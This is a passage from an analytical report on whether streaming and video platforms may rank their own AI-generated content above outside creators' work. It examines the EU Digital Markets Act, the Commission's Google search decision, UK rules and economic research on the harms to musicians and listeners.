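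House brands are also usually easy to recognize. Someone who buys a faulty AmazonBasics cable knows which brand to blame and may avoid it, but a listener who finds a track dull learns nothing about the service if the track's profile shows an invented artist. Ghost-artist names make the service less accountable, which also counts against it. However, the Korean judgments suggest that a platform need not explain its commercial reasons for a ranking.

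Listeners, however, don't buy songs one at a time. Someone who buys a house-brand kettle probably won't need another for years, so the rival loses that customer altogether. A listener who hears one house track can hear a harpist's track three minutes later, so the harpist loses only the third of a cent from one play. This weakens a complaint about shutting out rivals, at least while house tracks take only a few places on a playlist. The difference matters less once they fill most of it, because the harpist then keeps losing plays from the same listeners.

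The royalty pool also weakens individual complaints. When Amazon takes a lamp sale, one lamp maker loses it, but extra house streams that count toward the pool cost every rights holder a little. If they made up 1 percent of all streams, the ambient musician who earned €70,000 would lose €700, too little to justify hiring a lawyer. A label group with a quarter of the pool would lose €175,000 a month and could afford one. But if it used its own contract to protect only itself, small musicians would lose their most powerful ally. In a displacement case, by contrast, the harpist who loses her place on Sleep bears most of the loss herself.

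A factory can copy a lamp without using thousands of other people's lamps, but an AI music generator has to be trained on recordings, and these may include the work of the musicians it displaces. If a dominant service trained on uploads under terms that musicians couldn't refuse, the musicians would have a stronger case than Amazon's sellers, because the service would have used their work to build the product that competes with them. But Amazon's commitments cover only non-public data, and a released recording is public, so a musician would have to rely on copyright or on the unfairness of the terms. If the service trained only on licensed music, with the musicians' consent and reasonable payment, most of the difference from the lamp case would disappear, and the service would have roughly the same conflict of interest as a retailer that sells its own lamps.

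## Does the Digital Markets Act forbid it?

The EU's Digital Markets Act would probably stop YouTube and TikTok from ranking their own AI videos above comparable videos by outside creators. It would not stop Spotify from doing the same with music, because the Act doesn't cover music streaming. EU lawmakers passed the Act in 2022 so that the European Commission could act against the largest platforms without proving dominance and harm in every case, as it must under Article 102. The Commission's closest decision to the AI question partly concerns a solitaire game that Google coded and placed in its search results.

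The EU's separate AI Act covers matters such as safety and the labeling of AI content, but has no rules on whose work a platform ranks first. In *Regulating Gatekeeper AI and Data*, Hacker, Cordes and Rochon (2022) suggested that the Digital Markets Act would contain the most far-reaching EU rules for AI in the digital economy. This is probably true for a video platform's own AI content.

### Which services the Act covers

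The Act imposes duties on gatekeepers only for the services that the Commission has designated. To be designated, a service must belong to one of ten types, called core platform services. These include search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms and online intermediation services, such as marketplaces and app stores.

The company must also have EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. The service itself needs at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU, also for three years. The European Commission can designate a service below these thresholds after an investigation, as it did with Apple's iPadOS. A company above them can argue that its service isn't an important gateway between businesses and their customers. Google and Microsoft avoided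 designation for Gmail and Outlook.com this way, partly because email runs on open standards.

By April 2026 the European Commission had designated 23 services belonging to seven companies, according to its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). The companies are Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance (TikTok's owner), Meta and Microsoft.

| Service | Type under the Act | Does the ranking ban apply? |
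|---|---|---|
| Google Search | Search engine | Yes |
| YouTube | Video-sharing platform | Yes |
| TikTok, Facebook, Instagram | Social network | Yes |
| Amazon's marketplace, Apple's App Store | Online intermediation service | Yes |
| Apple Music, Amazon Music | None | No, although their owners are gatekeepers |
| Spotify, Deezer, Netflix | None | No |

The Act's duties apply only to a company's designated services. Apple may not favor Apple Music over Spotify in App Store search results. But the Act doesn't restrict how Apple fills the playlists inside Apple Music, because Apple Music is not a designated service.

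### The duties on ranking and data

Under Article 6(5) of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), gatekeepers "shall not treat more favourably" their own services and products than similar ones from other companies in ranking, indexing or crawling. Crawling means collecting material and indexing means storing and organizing it, so the ban also covers favoritism before ranking. The gatekeeper must also apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to its ranking.

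The Commission doesn't have to define a market, prove dominance or show that rivals lost customers. The gatekeeper can't defend itself by pointing to efficiencies, as it could under Article 102, and exemptions exist only on narrow grounds such as public health and public security. The gatekeeper must also be able to show that it complies, and the Commission can demand access to its data and algorithms, including most of the records that outside researchers lack when they try to measure bias.

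A gatekeeper's own product may still rank first on merit, so the Commission would need something like the matching or outcome test to show that YouTube, for example, had favored its own video. But it would only need to test whether YouTube treated similar videos differently, not how that affected the market, which is much harder to establish.

Article 6(2) bars a gatekeeper from using non-public data that its business users or their customers generate on the platform to compete with those businesses. The ban explicitly covers data on clicks, searches and views, including aggregated figures. If a creator's private statistics showed that viewers leave her rain videos whenever thunder starts, YouTube could not use that information to plan its own rain videos. It could still use her public view count and watch her videos like anyone else.

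The data duty resembles Amazon's 2022 commitments to the Commission, but it has no end date and binds every gatekeeper. It covers only data that isn't publicly available, so it doesn't settle whether Google may train a video generator on creators' public uploads. Viewing data for those videos is usually not public, and training a system on it to compete with the creators would be much harder to defend.

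### The decision against Google Search

On July 23, 2026, the European Commission found that Google ranked several of its own services more favorably than similar services from other companies. The 153-page decision covers nine services, according to *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026). Six help people buy, book or find something: product listings, flights, trains, lodging, local places and Google Maps. The other three provide translations, sports results and games. The Commission opened the case in March 2024, less than three weeks after Google's duties under the Act began. It took 28 months to reach a decision, compared with about seven years for the Google Shopping decision.

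The Commission applied a test with three parts:

1. Google offers a service that is distinct from its search engine, or additional to it, and shows it in or beside the search results.
2. Other companies offer similar services that also appear in the results.
3. Google treats its own service more favorably.

Suppose someone searches for a hotel in Lisbon, and Google shows a unit where they can filter and compare offers by price to book a room. The unit is a distinct service because it does more than find web pages. Booking.com and Expedia offer similar services and also appear in the results. If Google puts its unit at the top with pictures and filters and gives the others less prominent links, the third part is met too.

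Most of the argument will probably be about the first part. The law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results where they can find related information. Google's units can fall outside this definition by letting users do something other than search, such as compare offers or translate a phrase, or by drawing on a pre-selected pool of sources. Google's sports results fell outside it on the second ground because Google built them mainly from data licensed from a specific group of suppliers. Independent sports sites such as Kicker and L'Équipe had to rely on ordinary crawling and ranking.

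The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports a fine of €460 million for favoring these services in search. The other €430 million was for restrictions on app developers in the Google Play store. The search fine is 0.13 percent of Alphabet's turnover, while the maximum for a first breach is 10 percent. It comes to about €16 million for each month of the breach.

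The cease-and-desist order probably matters more than the fine. The Commission gave Google 60 days to treat other companies' services fairly and without discrimination. If Google fails to comply, the Commission can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily worldwide turnover. For Alphabet, that would be nearly €50 million a day, so ten days at the maximum would exceed the fine.

### Why the solitaire game matters

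When someone in the EU searched for phrases like "play solitaire", Google showed a box with a play button and an arrow that opened a menu of its other games and tools. Google had written the game's code itself, rather than finding the game on another website or receiving it through a data feed. The Commission therefore treated Google's games as a service distinct from the search engine, and found that Google favored them over similar services from other companies.

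This is the closest any EU decision has come to house content. Google made and owned the games, which included solitaire, and owed no outsider a payment when somebody played. It showed them to people who might otherwise have visited an independent game site. The test doesn't depend on who wrote the code, so the result should be the same if an AI model had written it. The Commission also didn't need to show that game sites were going out of business, which would have been difficult to prove.

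The comparison with AI videos is imperfect in two ways. The Commission ruled on Google's games as a service, not on whether each game is a service in its own right. It could also see the favoritism on the page, where Google's game had an interactive box and its rivals had ordinary links. A platform's AI video would appear in a feed with the same frame and buttons as every other video, so the Commission would have to get evidence of favoritism from the ranking software.

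In April 2026, *Google's Snake, Pac-Man and Solitaire face axe in EU due to DMA* (Hirst, 2026) reported that Google was testing results pages in the EU without its simple games and quizzes. Google could have tried to give outside games the same display, but removing its own was a simpler way to comply. A platform that had generated thousands of cheap AI videos might also remove them. Creators would be unlikely to object, but viewers who liked the videos would lose them.

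### What Google has done since

Google changed its search results across the European Economic Area, which includes the EU, in early September, about two weeks before the deadline. It reworked the units for comparison sites and added units for suppliers, according to Southern (2026), in *Google Rolls Out Redesigned Search Results Across The EEA*. The changes affect searches for hotels, flights, transport and products. Results from services such as Expedia and Booking.com can now appear before Google's own, according to Mehta (2026), in *Google Search is being forced to change*.

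Google says this makes its search engine worse. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, complained in July that the company had to remove features people love, such as instant prices for hotels and flights, and blamed "a small group of self-serving complainants" (Walker, in *Our statement on the European Commission's Search & Play Digital Markets Act*). Some users may well miss those features, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it*, pointed out that every figure behind Google's warning about quality came from Google.

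The companies that wanted the decision were not fully satisfied either. In the CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), the European railway association and other groups welcomed the decision but said the central issue was still how compliance would work in practice. The same problem would arise in a video feed. If YouTube were ordered to rank fairly, its engineers would still have to decide what counts as equal treatment for two videos with different audiences.

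In July, Google was considering an appeal against the search decision, according to PPC Land's *Google weighs appeal, says 890 million euro EU fine kills search* (2026). The appeals it announced in late September concern other orders under the Act. Google objects to sharing search data with competitors and to Android changes that it says would weaken security, according to Schwartz's *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (2026). If Google also appealed the search decision, it would still have to comply unless a court suspended the order.

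### AI answers in search

The July decision does not cover Google's AI Overviews or its chatbot-style AI Mode. Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to both, and the Commission is still discussing those proposals with the company.

The placement of AI Overviews clearly favors Google, but it is less clear that they are a distinct service. Google could argue that a short summary of pages its search engine found, with links to them, is just a new way of presenting search results. The European Commission's *DMA Review* distinguishes between AI that is an integral part of a designated service, which the Act already covers, and AI that is a service of its own. This distinction could help Google, because if AI Overviews are part of Google Search, the Act's duties apply to them, but Google would not be favoring a separate service by putting them first.

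The argument gets weaker as the AI does more. If AI Mode lets someone compare hotel offers by price and start a booking, it has the functions that made Google's lodging unit a distinct service. If it writes a playable solitaire game on request, it does what the games unit did. Asking it to draft a letter also has little to do with searching the internet.

Publishers also have a problem with the second part of the test, which would require a newspaper to show that its article and Google's summary are similar services. People read one in place of the other, but a newspaper reports events and Google condenses what others have reported. A rival AI search company such as Perplexity could argue similarity much more easily.

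Respondents to the Commission's review of the Act disagreed about whether it needs to change. Publishers asked for an amendment that would explicitly extend Article 6(5) to AI services, which suggests they don't trust the current wording to protect them. Many other respondents thought strict enforcement of the existing rules would be enough, and a smaller group, including gatekeepers, called for caution because the market is young and competitive.

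### YouTube's own AI videos

Suppose YouTube generated ten thousand videos of rain on windows, published them on its own channels and recommended them ahead of similar videos by outside creators. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.9.2023 designating Alphabet as a gatekeeper* (2023) lists YouTube as a core platform service under the Act. The Act defines ranking as the relative prominence of goods or services on platforms including video-sharing services and social networks, even if the platform presents only one result. That includes autoplay, where the software picks the next video.

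A single video would probably count as a product or service under the Act. Recital 51 in the preamble gives examples of gatekeepers reserving a better position for their own products or services, including "videos distributed through a video-sharing platform". Recitals don't create duties, but EU courts use them to interpret the articles. Google's best argument would be that a video is content in everyday language, not a product or service, and that the July decision concerned whole services such as flight search. The Commission could avoid the issue by treating YouTube's ten thousand videos as one service, as it did with Google's games.

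Google might also argue that its rain videos, unlike the solitaire game, are not distinct from the platform, because people use YouTube to watch videos but don't use a search engine to play games. There are two good replies. The recital mentions the need for a distinct service only in connection with search engines, and lists videos as a separate example. EU law also defines a video-sharing platform by content for which the provider has no editorial responsibility. Google would have that responsibility for videos it made and published itself, so they would fall outside the definition, much as a game it coded itself fell outside the definition of a search engine.

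The Act is also better suited than Article 102 to dealing with a bias based on cost. If YouTube's software ranked videos by how much YouTube would earn, one of its own videos would count about 2.2 times as much as an ordinary outside video with the same audience and advertising, because YouTube would keep all of the ad revenue instead of 45 percent. Under Article 102, YouTube could argue that ranking by earnings doesn't discriminate by origin. That argument would be weaker under the Act, because Recital 52, which the European Commission quoted when it opened the Google case, rules out "any form of differentiated or preferential treatment" by legal, commercial or technical means.

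But the ban on favoritism covers only products and services that the gatekeeper offers itself or through a business it controls. If YouTube licensed the rain videos from an independent production company for a small flat fee, the effect on other creators would be the same, but the videos would belong to a third party. Article 6(5) might not apply, unless the Commission relied on the more general duty to rank on fair and non-discriminatory conditions. An arrangement modeled on Spotify's Perfect Fit Content could therefore escape the Act's clearest rule even on a designated platform.

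Videos that creators make with Google's AI tools raise a similar difficulty. The French competition authority worried that platforms might promote such videos. But the videos belong to the creators, and YouTube would be favoring its video generator, which doesn't appear in the ranking. A company that sells a rival generator would have to persuade the Commission that boosting the videos is a way of boosting the generator. The general duty of fair ranking looks like the better basis for that complaint too.

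### A TikTok feed

TikTok is listed as a social network, so the same ban applies if ByteDance ranks its own AI videos above similar ones by outsiders in the main feed. Recital 51 also mentions products and services that a social network makes prominent in its newsfeed. The legal analysis is therefore close to the analysis for YouTube, and TikTok could not avoid the ban by showing one video at a time.

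Proving the breach would be harder than in search. On a results page, two services answer the same query, and anyone can see which comes first. Two TikTok users may never see the same sequence of videos, and neither has entered a query. The Commission would have to compare how often TikTok showed its own videos and outsiders' videos to similar people, after accounting for how those people were likely to respond. It could demand an experiment in which the software had no information about who owned each video, but it would need to know enough about the software to request one.

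ByteDance has also been fighting its designation. The EU's General Court upheld it in July 2024, and the company appealed to the Court of Justice. The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), published in May, lists the case as still pending. If ByteDance won, TikTok's duties under the Act could disappear, but YouTube's would remain.

### A Spotify playlist

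If Spotify generated "Rain on Glass" and put it at the top of Sleep, the harpist would have no claim under the Act. Music streaming doesn't match any of the ten types of service the Act covers, though Spotify is probably large enough to qualify.

The nearest match would be an online intermediation service, which helps businesses and consumers start direct transactions with each other. Amazon's marketplace qualifies because a shopper buys a lamp from the seller. A Spotify listener buys nothing from the harpist, because she or her distributor licenses the music to Spotify and the listener pays Spotify for access to its whole catalog. Bandcamp, where people buy albums from musicians, fits the definition much better but is far too small to be a gatekeeper.

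Spotify's video podcasts come closer to video sharing, since outsiders upload them. Even if they met the definition and the size thresholds, designating them would not cover music playlists. The Commission can also designate smaller services after an investigation, but only services of the listed types, so that power doesn't help the harpist either.

If the harpist posts "Lullaby in D" as a video on YouTube, the Act protects it from YouTube favoring its own generated lullabies, but it doesn't protect the same recording from Spotify favoring its own music. Lawmakers chose to list the types of service where they saw entrenched gatekeepers, which makes the rules more predictable for companies but leaves gaps like this one.

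In its first review of the Act, published in April 2026, the Commission concluded that the law remains fit for purpose and proposed no amendments, so the gap won't close soon. Some respondents had asked it to add new types of service, including video streaming services such as Netflix and Disney+. The Commission's summary doesn't mention music streaming among its examples. The Commission said it would keep monitoring whether the list of covered services needs to change.

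To add music streaming to the Act, the Commission would normally investigate the market, which can take 18 months, and then propose an amendment to the European Parliament and the Council. The next regular review is due in 2029. Supporters of an amendment could say that Spotify plays the same two roles as YouTube. Opponents could reply that musicians can upload to every music service at once, and that the Commission has said publicly that it is too early to change a law that has applied for only two years. For now, complaints about Spotify's ranking belong under Article 102, where dominance is difficult to prove.

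### Rules about explaining a ranking

Two other EU laws cover more companies than the Digital Markets Act but mostly require them to explain their practices. The Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 applies to marketplaces, app stores and search engines of any size. Article 7 requires a marketplace to disclose any different treatment it gives its own goods or services compared with those of its business users, along with the main reasons, but does not forbid it from favoring its own.

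The Platform-to-Business Regulation uses the same definition of an online intermediation service as the Digital Markets Act, so it doesn't cover Spotify for the same reason. In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. Parliament and the Council have to approve the repeal, and they would need to preserve the definitions that the Digital Markets Act borrows from the regulation.

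The Digital Services Act of 2022 covers online platforms more broadly, except those run by small companies. Article 27 requires a platform to state in its terms the main parameters of its recommender systems (the software that suggests what to watch, read or hear), including the most significant criteria and why they matter. If users can choose between several ways of ranking, the platform must make that choice easy to reach.

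YouTube and TikTok clearly fall under Article 27. Spotify should too when it recommends podcasts that users upload, but it is less clear how far the rule covers music licensed from labels. Where it applies, a platform whose software gave significant weight to low royalties would have to disclose that. A vague phrase such as "commercial considerations" might suffice unless a regulator challenged it. But regulators could act on a specific statement that turned out to be false, as South Korea's did over Coupang's description of its ranking.

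The Digital Services Act also lets approved researchers request internal data from the very largest platforms to study risks to society, including risks to media pluralism. A researcher could use this data to study whether YouTube's recommendations reduce the variety of what people see. Requests must be for studying such risks, so a creator could not use this provision just to find out why her views fell.

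### The UK's rules for Google

The United Kingdom has its own system, under which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a company "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity and then set conduct requirements for it. The CMA gave Google this status in general search in October 2025. In *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services*, it explained that Google handles more than 90 percent of general searches and that businesses and content creators depend on search to reach people.

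The CMA included AI Overviews and AI Mode in the designation, so it doesn't first have to decide whether they are a distinct service. In January 2026 it proposed requiring Google to rank results fairly and transparently, including in its AI features, and to let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews without leaving ordinary search. The proposals go further than the July decision in Brussels on AI answers, but they concern search and would not cover YouTube's own feed.

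British law also has no fixed list of service types. The CMA could in principle investigate a music service with more than £1 billion of UK turnover if the service had substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. In 2022, after studying music streaming, the CMA decided against a full market investigation. Generative AI has since given streaming services a cheap way to make their own music, so the CMA could reasonably reach a different view if one started doing so.

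## Who is harmed, and what can platforms say in their defense?

Musicians and video makers lose most directly when a platform favors its own AI content. Listeners can lose too if playlists get duller, artists are invented, or the fee stays the same while the service's costs fall. Platforms reply that cheap content keeps prices down, that people who are half asleep don't mind what they hear, and that shops have always promoted their own goods. Nobody has measured these effects for a platform's own AI content, because nobody has documented a platform promoting it. The evidence comes from online shops, AI content uploaded by outsiders, and economic models, none of which matches streaming exactly.

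### Lost income and the retailer's defense

If the platform's AI-generated track "Rain on Glass" replaces the harpist's music on the Sleep playlist, she loses income. The harm goes beyond ordinary competition only if the platform's ranking caused the loss, because a musician isn't entitled to listeners who prefer another track.

The closest measurement is of creators' own use of AI. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) cites a study of the illustration site Pixiv, which found that artists who did not adopt AI lost the most attention from viewers, while some adopters cut their costs. Adopting AI would help a musician less if a music service ranked its own tracks first, because she would still be competing for the remaining places.

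Platforms point out that every retailer promotes its own goods. ITIF's *Please, Help Yourself* (2021), a report from a Washington think tank, argues that companies have long done this, to consumers' benefit, and that enforcers should judge each case separately instead of banning the practice. Etro, who has disclosed that he consulted for Amazon, gives the economic reasoning in *e-Commerce platforms and self-preferencing* (2023), a survey of research on the company. If many outside sellers offer the same lamp and compete so hard that they make almost no profit, Amazon can earn as much from their commissions as from selling its own. It gains by promoting its own lamp only if it can supply one more cheaply, in which case it also charges less.

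Sellers with fewer competitors add a markup on top of Amazon's commission, so shoppers overpay. *Should platforms be allowed to sell on their own marketplaces?* (Hagiu, Teh and Wright, 2022) models what happens when the platform also sells its own products. An outside seller can't charge €40 for a lamp if a similar house lamp costs €30 on the same page, even if few people buy the house lamp. If a regulator barred the platform from selling, the outside seller could go back to €40. Hagiu and colleagues found that a ban can therefore hurt consumers even when the platform copies sellers' products and favors its own. In the cases they consider most realistic, a rule against copying and favoritism works better because it keeps the cheaper lamp on sale and the outside seller's lamp visible.

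Research on real prices gives less consistent results. Eisfeld, Yan and Yu (2026) find in a preliminary paper on Amazon that a platform's presence as a retailer can raise or lower its rivals' prices. The defense is also weak for music, because the harpist's track, unlike a lamp, has no separate price to lower.

Etro's survey mentions another motive from the Hagiu model that does apply to streaming. Shoppers may discover a product on a marketplace and then buy it elsewhere, so the marketplace gains by hiding sellers who have other outlets. A listener who discovers the harpist on Sleep might buy her album on Bandcamp or a ticket to her concert, and the service would earn nothing from either. An invented artist has no concerts for listeners to spend money on.

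### Whether savings have reached subscribers or artists

On the imaginary service with 10 million subscribers, moving a tenth of listening to house tracks saved €7 million a month, or 70 cents per subscriber. If the service cut its fee from €10 to €9.30, many people would probably accept a few generated tracks on a sleep playlist. It could instead spend the money on something subscribers value, such as better sound or more audiobooks.

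There is no public evidence that subscribers have benefited from the savings. Spotify kept its individual US plan at $9.99 for twelve years, then raised it to $10.99 in 2023 and $11.99 in 2024. Pelly dates its Perfect Fit Content program to 2017, so the price rose while the program was running. The program might still have delayed the increases or made them smaller, but testing that would require Spotify's figures for its savings in each country. If prices rose less where cheap tracks had a larger share of listening, subscribers probably received some of the benefit.

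A service that could lose subscribers to Apple Music has some reason to pass its savings on to them, but less reason if every service makes the same savings and none cuts prices. In Bourreau and Gaudin's model, the fee falls partly to compensate subscribers for a mix they like less, so a discount can overstate what they gain.

Deezer's own noise tracks are excluded from the royalty pool, which should leave more money for artists, but a pop star gains far more than the sound recordist whose rain tracks Deezer deleted. Spotify has not said where any savings from Perfect Fit Content went.

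### Fewer new works

Musicians who expect the service to copy or bury their work have less reason to make more of it. The best-known evidence of this reaction comes from Amazon. In *Competing with Complementors*, Zhu and Liu (2018) identified a large set of products that only outside sellers offered. Ten months later, Amazon had started selling 3 percent of them, mainly those with higher sales and better reviews.

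Zhu and Liu then compared those products with similar ones that Amazon had left alone. Where Amazon had entered, the outside sellers put less effort into growing on the site. Demand rose, though, and shipping became cheaper, so shoppers benefited at least in the short run. Amazon was also less likely to enter when a product took a lot of effort to sell, for example because buyers asked many questions about it.

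That restraint would be weaker in music, because sleep tracks don't need customer support and a generator can make another one for almost nothing. If ambient musicians reacted as Amazon's sellers did, they would put less into new recordings after the service entered their niche. The short-run benefits apply less to music, because a playlist has no shipping costs to cut.

Evidence from the Chinese retailer JD.com suggests that platforms' own products don't always hurt outside sellers. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study in which outside sellers raised their prices by an average of 1.2 percent after JD.com introduced competing products, and their sales volumes still grew by 4.8 percent. The study suggests that platforms enter only when there is enough demand for everyone. *Hybrid Platform Competition* (Li, Li and Luo, 2026) concludes from a model that platforms add their own products mainly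 to attract buyers.

If an excellent sleep playlist attracted enough new subscribers to a streaming service, the royalty pool would grow and outside musicians could gain. But extra listening by existing subscribers only spreads the same pool over more plays. This defense also fits ghost artists poorly, because a service can't easily advertise a track while hiding that it owns it, although the playlist around the track may still be popular.

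Musicians might also keep publishing but switch to AI themselves. In Chaimanowong's model, original work could nearly disappear this way. Each creator can make an item by hand, which costs money but matches a particular taste, or take a random item from an AI generator for free. People focus on items close to their own tastes, so each item earns less when it competes with many similar ones. The platform can't tell handmade items from AI-generated ones.

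In a simulation with a poorly trained generator, almost every creator used AI. Chaimanowong then had the platform pay a bonus for any item that earned more than a set amount. AI items tend to cluster together and split their audience, while handmade items for neglected tastes earn more, so the bonus mostly goes to handmade work without the platform having to detect AI. Revenue rose by more than the bonuses cost, which raised profit per consumer from 0.781 to 0.806, on a scale where the maximum was 0.9. A lower threshold raised revenue further, but the added bonuses cost more than the added revenue, and profit fell back to 0.789.

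The result depends on how bad the AI is. In a simpler example, the generator makes too little of what half of the audience wants. If it supplies 20 or 30 percent of the ideal amount for them, the platform gains by paying bonuses. If it supplies 40 percent, the platform does best by paying nothing and letting everyone use AI. A service with a good generator might therefore have no commercial reason to support human-made music.

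Chaimanowong's simulation also assumes that the platform keeps 90 percent of the revenue, although the paper puts the usual commission at 30 to 45 percent. Creators who get only a tenth of the revenue have little reason to make anything by hand, so the simulation probably exaggerates how quickly original work disappears. But a platform that owned the AI items would also keep the share of revenue that creators would otherwise get from them, and would have less to gain from paying for handmade ones.

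### Less variety

Chaimanowong repeated the simulation over ten rounds, training each new generator on the content the platform had carried in the previous round. Most of the audience had one of two quite different tastes. For sleep music, one group might like very sparse piano and the other dense rain. Without bonuses, small errors built up from one generator to the next, and by the tenth round most of the content lay midway between the two tastes, where almost nobody wanted it.

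The platform made less money by allowing this. Its profit over the ten rounds was 7.602 without bonuses and 8.191 with the best bonus scheme, a gain of almost 8 percent. By the final round, the gap had widened to nearly 14 percent. If a real service behaved like the simulated one, it would be in its own interest to keep musicians working.

A real company could avoid most of the decline more cheaply because it doesn't have to train only on last year's uploads. It could keep an archive of older human recordings, or discard a new generator that was worse than the previous one. But the archive would not supply new styles. A generator trained on harp music recorded before 2026 might make pleasant lullabies for decades without developing a new style of lullaby.

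*The Influence of Generative AI on Content Platforms* (Zhang, 2024) simulates a market with human creators, AI creators and consumers. After AI arrived, the number of human creators fell. Consumers were better off at first but became less satisfied as the volume of content made good items harder to find. Recommendations that strongly favored high-quality content helped initially but later drove out small creators. The best long-run results came from a moderate preference for quality, a 20 percent platform fee and no subsidies for human creators.

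The bias in this simulation is toward quality, whoever made the item, so it isn't direct evidence about a platform that boosts its own tracks. It does suggest that a ranking can reduce variety even when the platform doesn't favor its own content, so a playlist that lacks variety is weak evidence of self-preferencing. Zhang and Chaimanowong also disagree about paying creators, probably in part because Zhang's subsidies go to human creators in general, while Chaimanowong's bonuses reach only items that earn well.

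Platforms can answer that AI also makes niche music affordable. A service could generate lullabies in a language with too few speakers to pay for a studio recording. To test whether AI content makes a real playlist more or less varied, a researcher could measure how different its tracks sound from one another, and how many separate makers they have, before and after the platform adds its own AI tracks. Counting artist names would not show the number of makers, because one generator can release tracks under many names.

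### What listeners know and whether they mind

Most people seem unable to recognize AI music by ear. In November 2025, Deezer published an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries. They heard three tracks, two fully AI-generated, and 97 percent failed to tell the AI tracks from the real one. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if a person had to get all three right, someone guessing at random would fail about 88 percent of the time. The test used finished songs, and a few quiet piano notes over rain would probably be even harder to judge.

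In the same survey, 80 percent wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music, and about half felt uncomfortable that they couldn't tell the difference. Deezer already labeled AI music, so it had an interest in showing demand for labels. People also don't always act on what they say in surveys, so someone who wants labels might still leave a sleep playlist running after seeing one.

Experiments outside music suggest that labels change behavior. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) reviews several. In one, customers responded similarly to chatbots and human sales agents, but bought less once they learned that the agent was a chatbot. In another, AI-written messages made people feel heard, but less so once they knew that AI had written them. In an experiment with cloned voices, however, disclosure sometimes didn't reduce trust, perhaps because the voice was useful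 anyway. A sleep track may be more like the cloned voice than like a personal message.

Platforms can still argue that background listeners don't mind. A person who wants steady sound to mask traffic gets it from the AI-generated "Rain on Glass" as well as from a recording of real rain. But some people who don't notice the substitution would object if they knew, perhaps because they believe their subscription supports musicians. They are paying for something they aren't getting, even though they enjoy the sound just as much.

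An experiment could separate the two groups. A service would randomly assign subscribers to one of three versions of the same sleep playlist. One would have no labels, one would label the AI tracks, and one would label the tracks the service owns. The service would then count how many people in each group switched to a playlist of outside musicians. The labels and the option to switch would have to appear before playback, since people who are asleep won't see labels on later tracks. The ownership label matters because people might accept AI music from an independent maker but not from the company that picks the playlist, or the reverse.

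Wu and colleagues also modeled when a platform benefits from requiring creators to label AI content. In the model, viewers value labeled items less and punish creators whom the platform catches hiding AI use. Mandatory labels increase the platform's profit only when AI is moderately good and saves a moderate amount of money. Even then, they reduce creators' total income after costs.

A platform that makes its own AI content has less reason to require labels than the model suggests, because it would itself bear the burden of a label on every track it made. It would also decide which of its own tracks needed labels, and others would be poorly placed to catch a mistake.

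### Weaker bargaining power

Musicians who aren't replaced can also lose, because a service that could replace them can offer them less money. Bourreau and Gaudin showed that the threat of steering listeners elsewhere may be enough to lower royalties.

ESMT Berlin's *The umpire can’t also own the team* summarizes an economic model of platforms that also sell their own products. In the model, when the platform's product gets better or cheaper to make, the platform raises the fee it charges outside sellers. Consumers end up worse off, even though a company's lower costs usually benefit its customers. The platform raises the fee because losing outside sales matters less to it when some of those customers will buy its own product instead. Generative AI lowers the cost of a platform's own content to nearly nothing, so by the same reasoning, a service with its own generator would have more reason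 to reduce the share it pays to musicians.

Etro's survey describes an opposing effect. If sellers leave because they earn too little, the platform loses commissions and may lower its fees to bring them back. Which effect is larger depends on the model. The possibility of lower fees would help the harpist only if her leaving hurt the service, which is less likely when the service can generate a substitute.

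The service may also need musicians for training data. *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) models a platform whose own AI competes with creators for attention. Creators decide how good to make their work and whether the AI may learn from it. The platform promises them a percentage of what the AI earns, divided according to how much each contributed. If the percentage is zero, no creator shares work with the AI, because doing so only strengthens a competitor.

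A creator gains by sharing if the promised percentage is larger than her share of the total quality on the platform, including the AI's output. With 20 equally good creators and no one sharing yet, each would need more than 5 percent. If 19 of them share, and the AI turns each unit of their quality into half a unit of its own, the last one would need more than about 3.4 percent. A star with 30 percent of the total quality would initially need more than 30 percent.

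A platform with thousands of small creators can get their consent for very little, because each one knows that her refusal would hardly weaken the AI. Each agreement also makes refusing less worthwhile for the rest, as in a prisoner's dilemma. They might all do better by bargaining together. This is more pessimistic than the remix deals suggest, since Universal can negotiate for many artists at once and the harpist probably can't.

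Sharing more of the money with creators also benefits listeners. In Keinan and Ben-Porat's simulations with 20 creators, a larger share led creators to produce more and better work, while a stronger AI reduced both their output and their average income. The platforms with the strongest AI earned most by promising creators a larger share, even though they could get consent with a smaller one.

The model assumes that people visit the platform only for human work, and that creators may refuse to share their work. The first assumption gives the platform a strong reason to keep creators productive. That reason would be weaker for a service whose subscribers mainly want sleep sounds. The second assumption doesn't describe YouTube, where, according to the European Commission, uploaders must allow Google to train on their videos. Royalty rates over time would show whether musicians are losing bargaining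 power. If independent musicians accepted bigger royalty discounts on services with more house content, and not on others, that would be some evidence for the models.

### Spam and fraud

The platforms' best defense in the cases seen so far is probably that their own content replaces spam. When a service replaces outsiders' noise recordings with its own, which earn nothing from the royalty pool, nobody can collect royalties by uploading the same static thousands of times.

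But a service can remove spam without replacing it with its own tracks. Deezer could have deleted only the copies of static and kept the forest recordings, and Spotify chose to pay less for noise rather than replace it.

A service that keeps the payout on its own tracks also has a conflict of interest in policing fake plays. Fake plays of an outsider's track take money from other musicians, so the service has reasons to stop them, if only to keep its labels happy. Fake plays of its own tracks would increase its share of the pool, so it could benefit without creating any, just by looking for them less carefully.

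The defense is convincing to the extent that house tracks replace fraudulent or duplicate ones. An auditor could sample the removed tracks and check how many had real listeners. If most did, the service was displacing competitors.

### What each remedy would fix

The possible remedies deal with different harms, so combining them can make sense.

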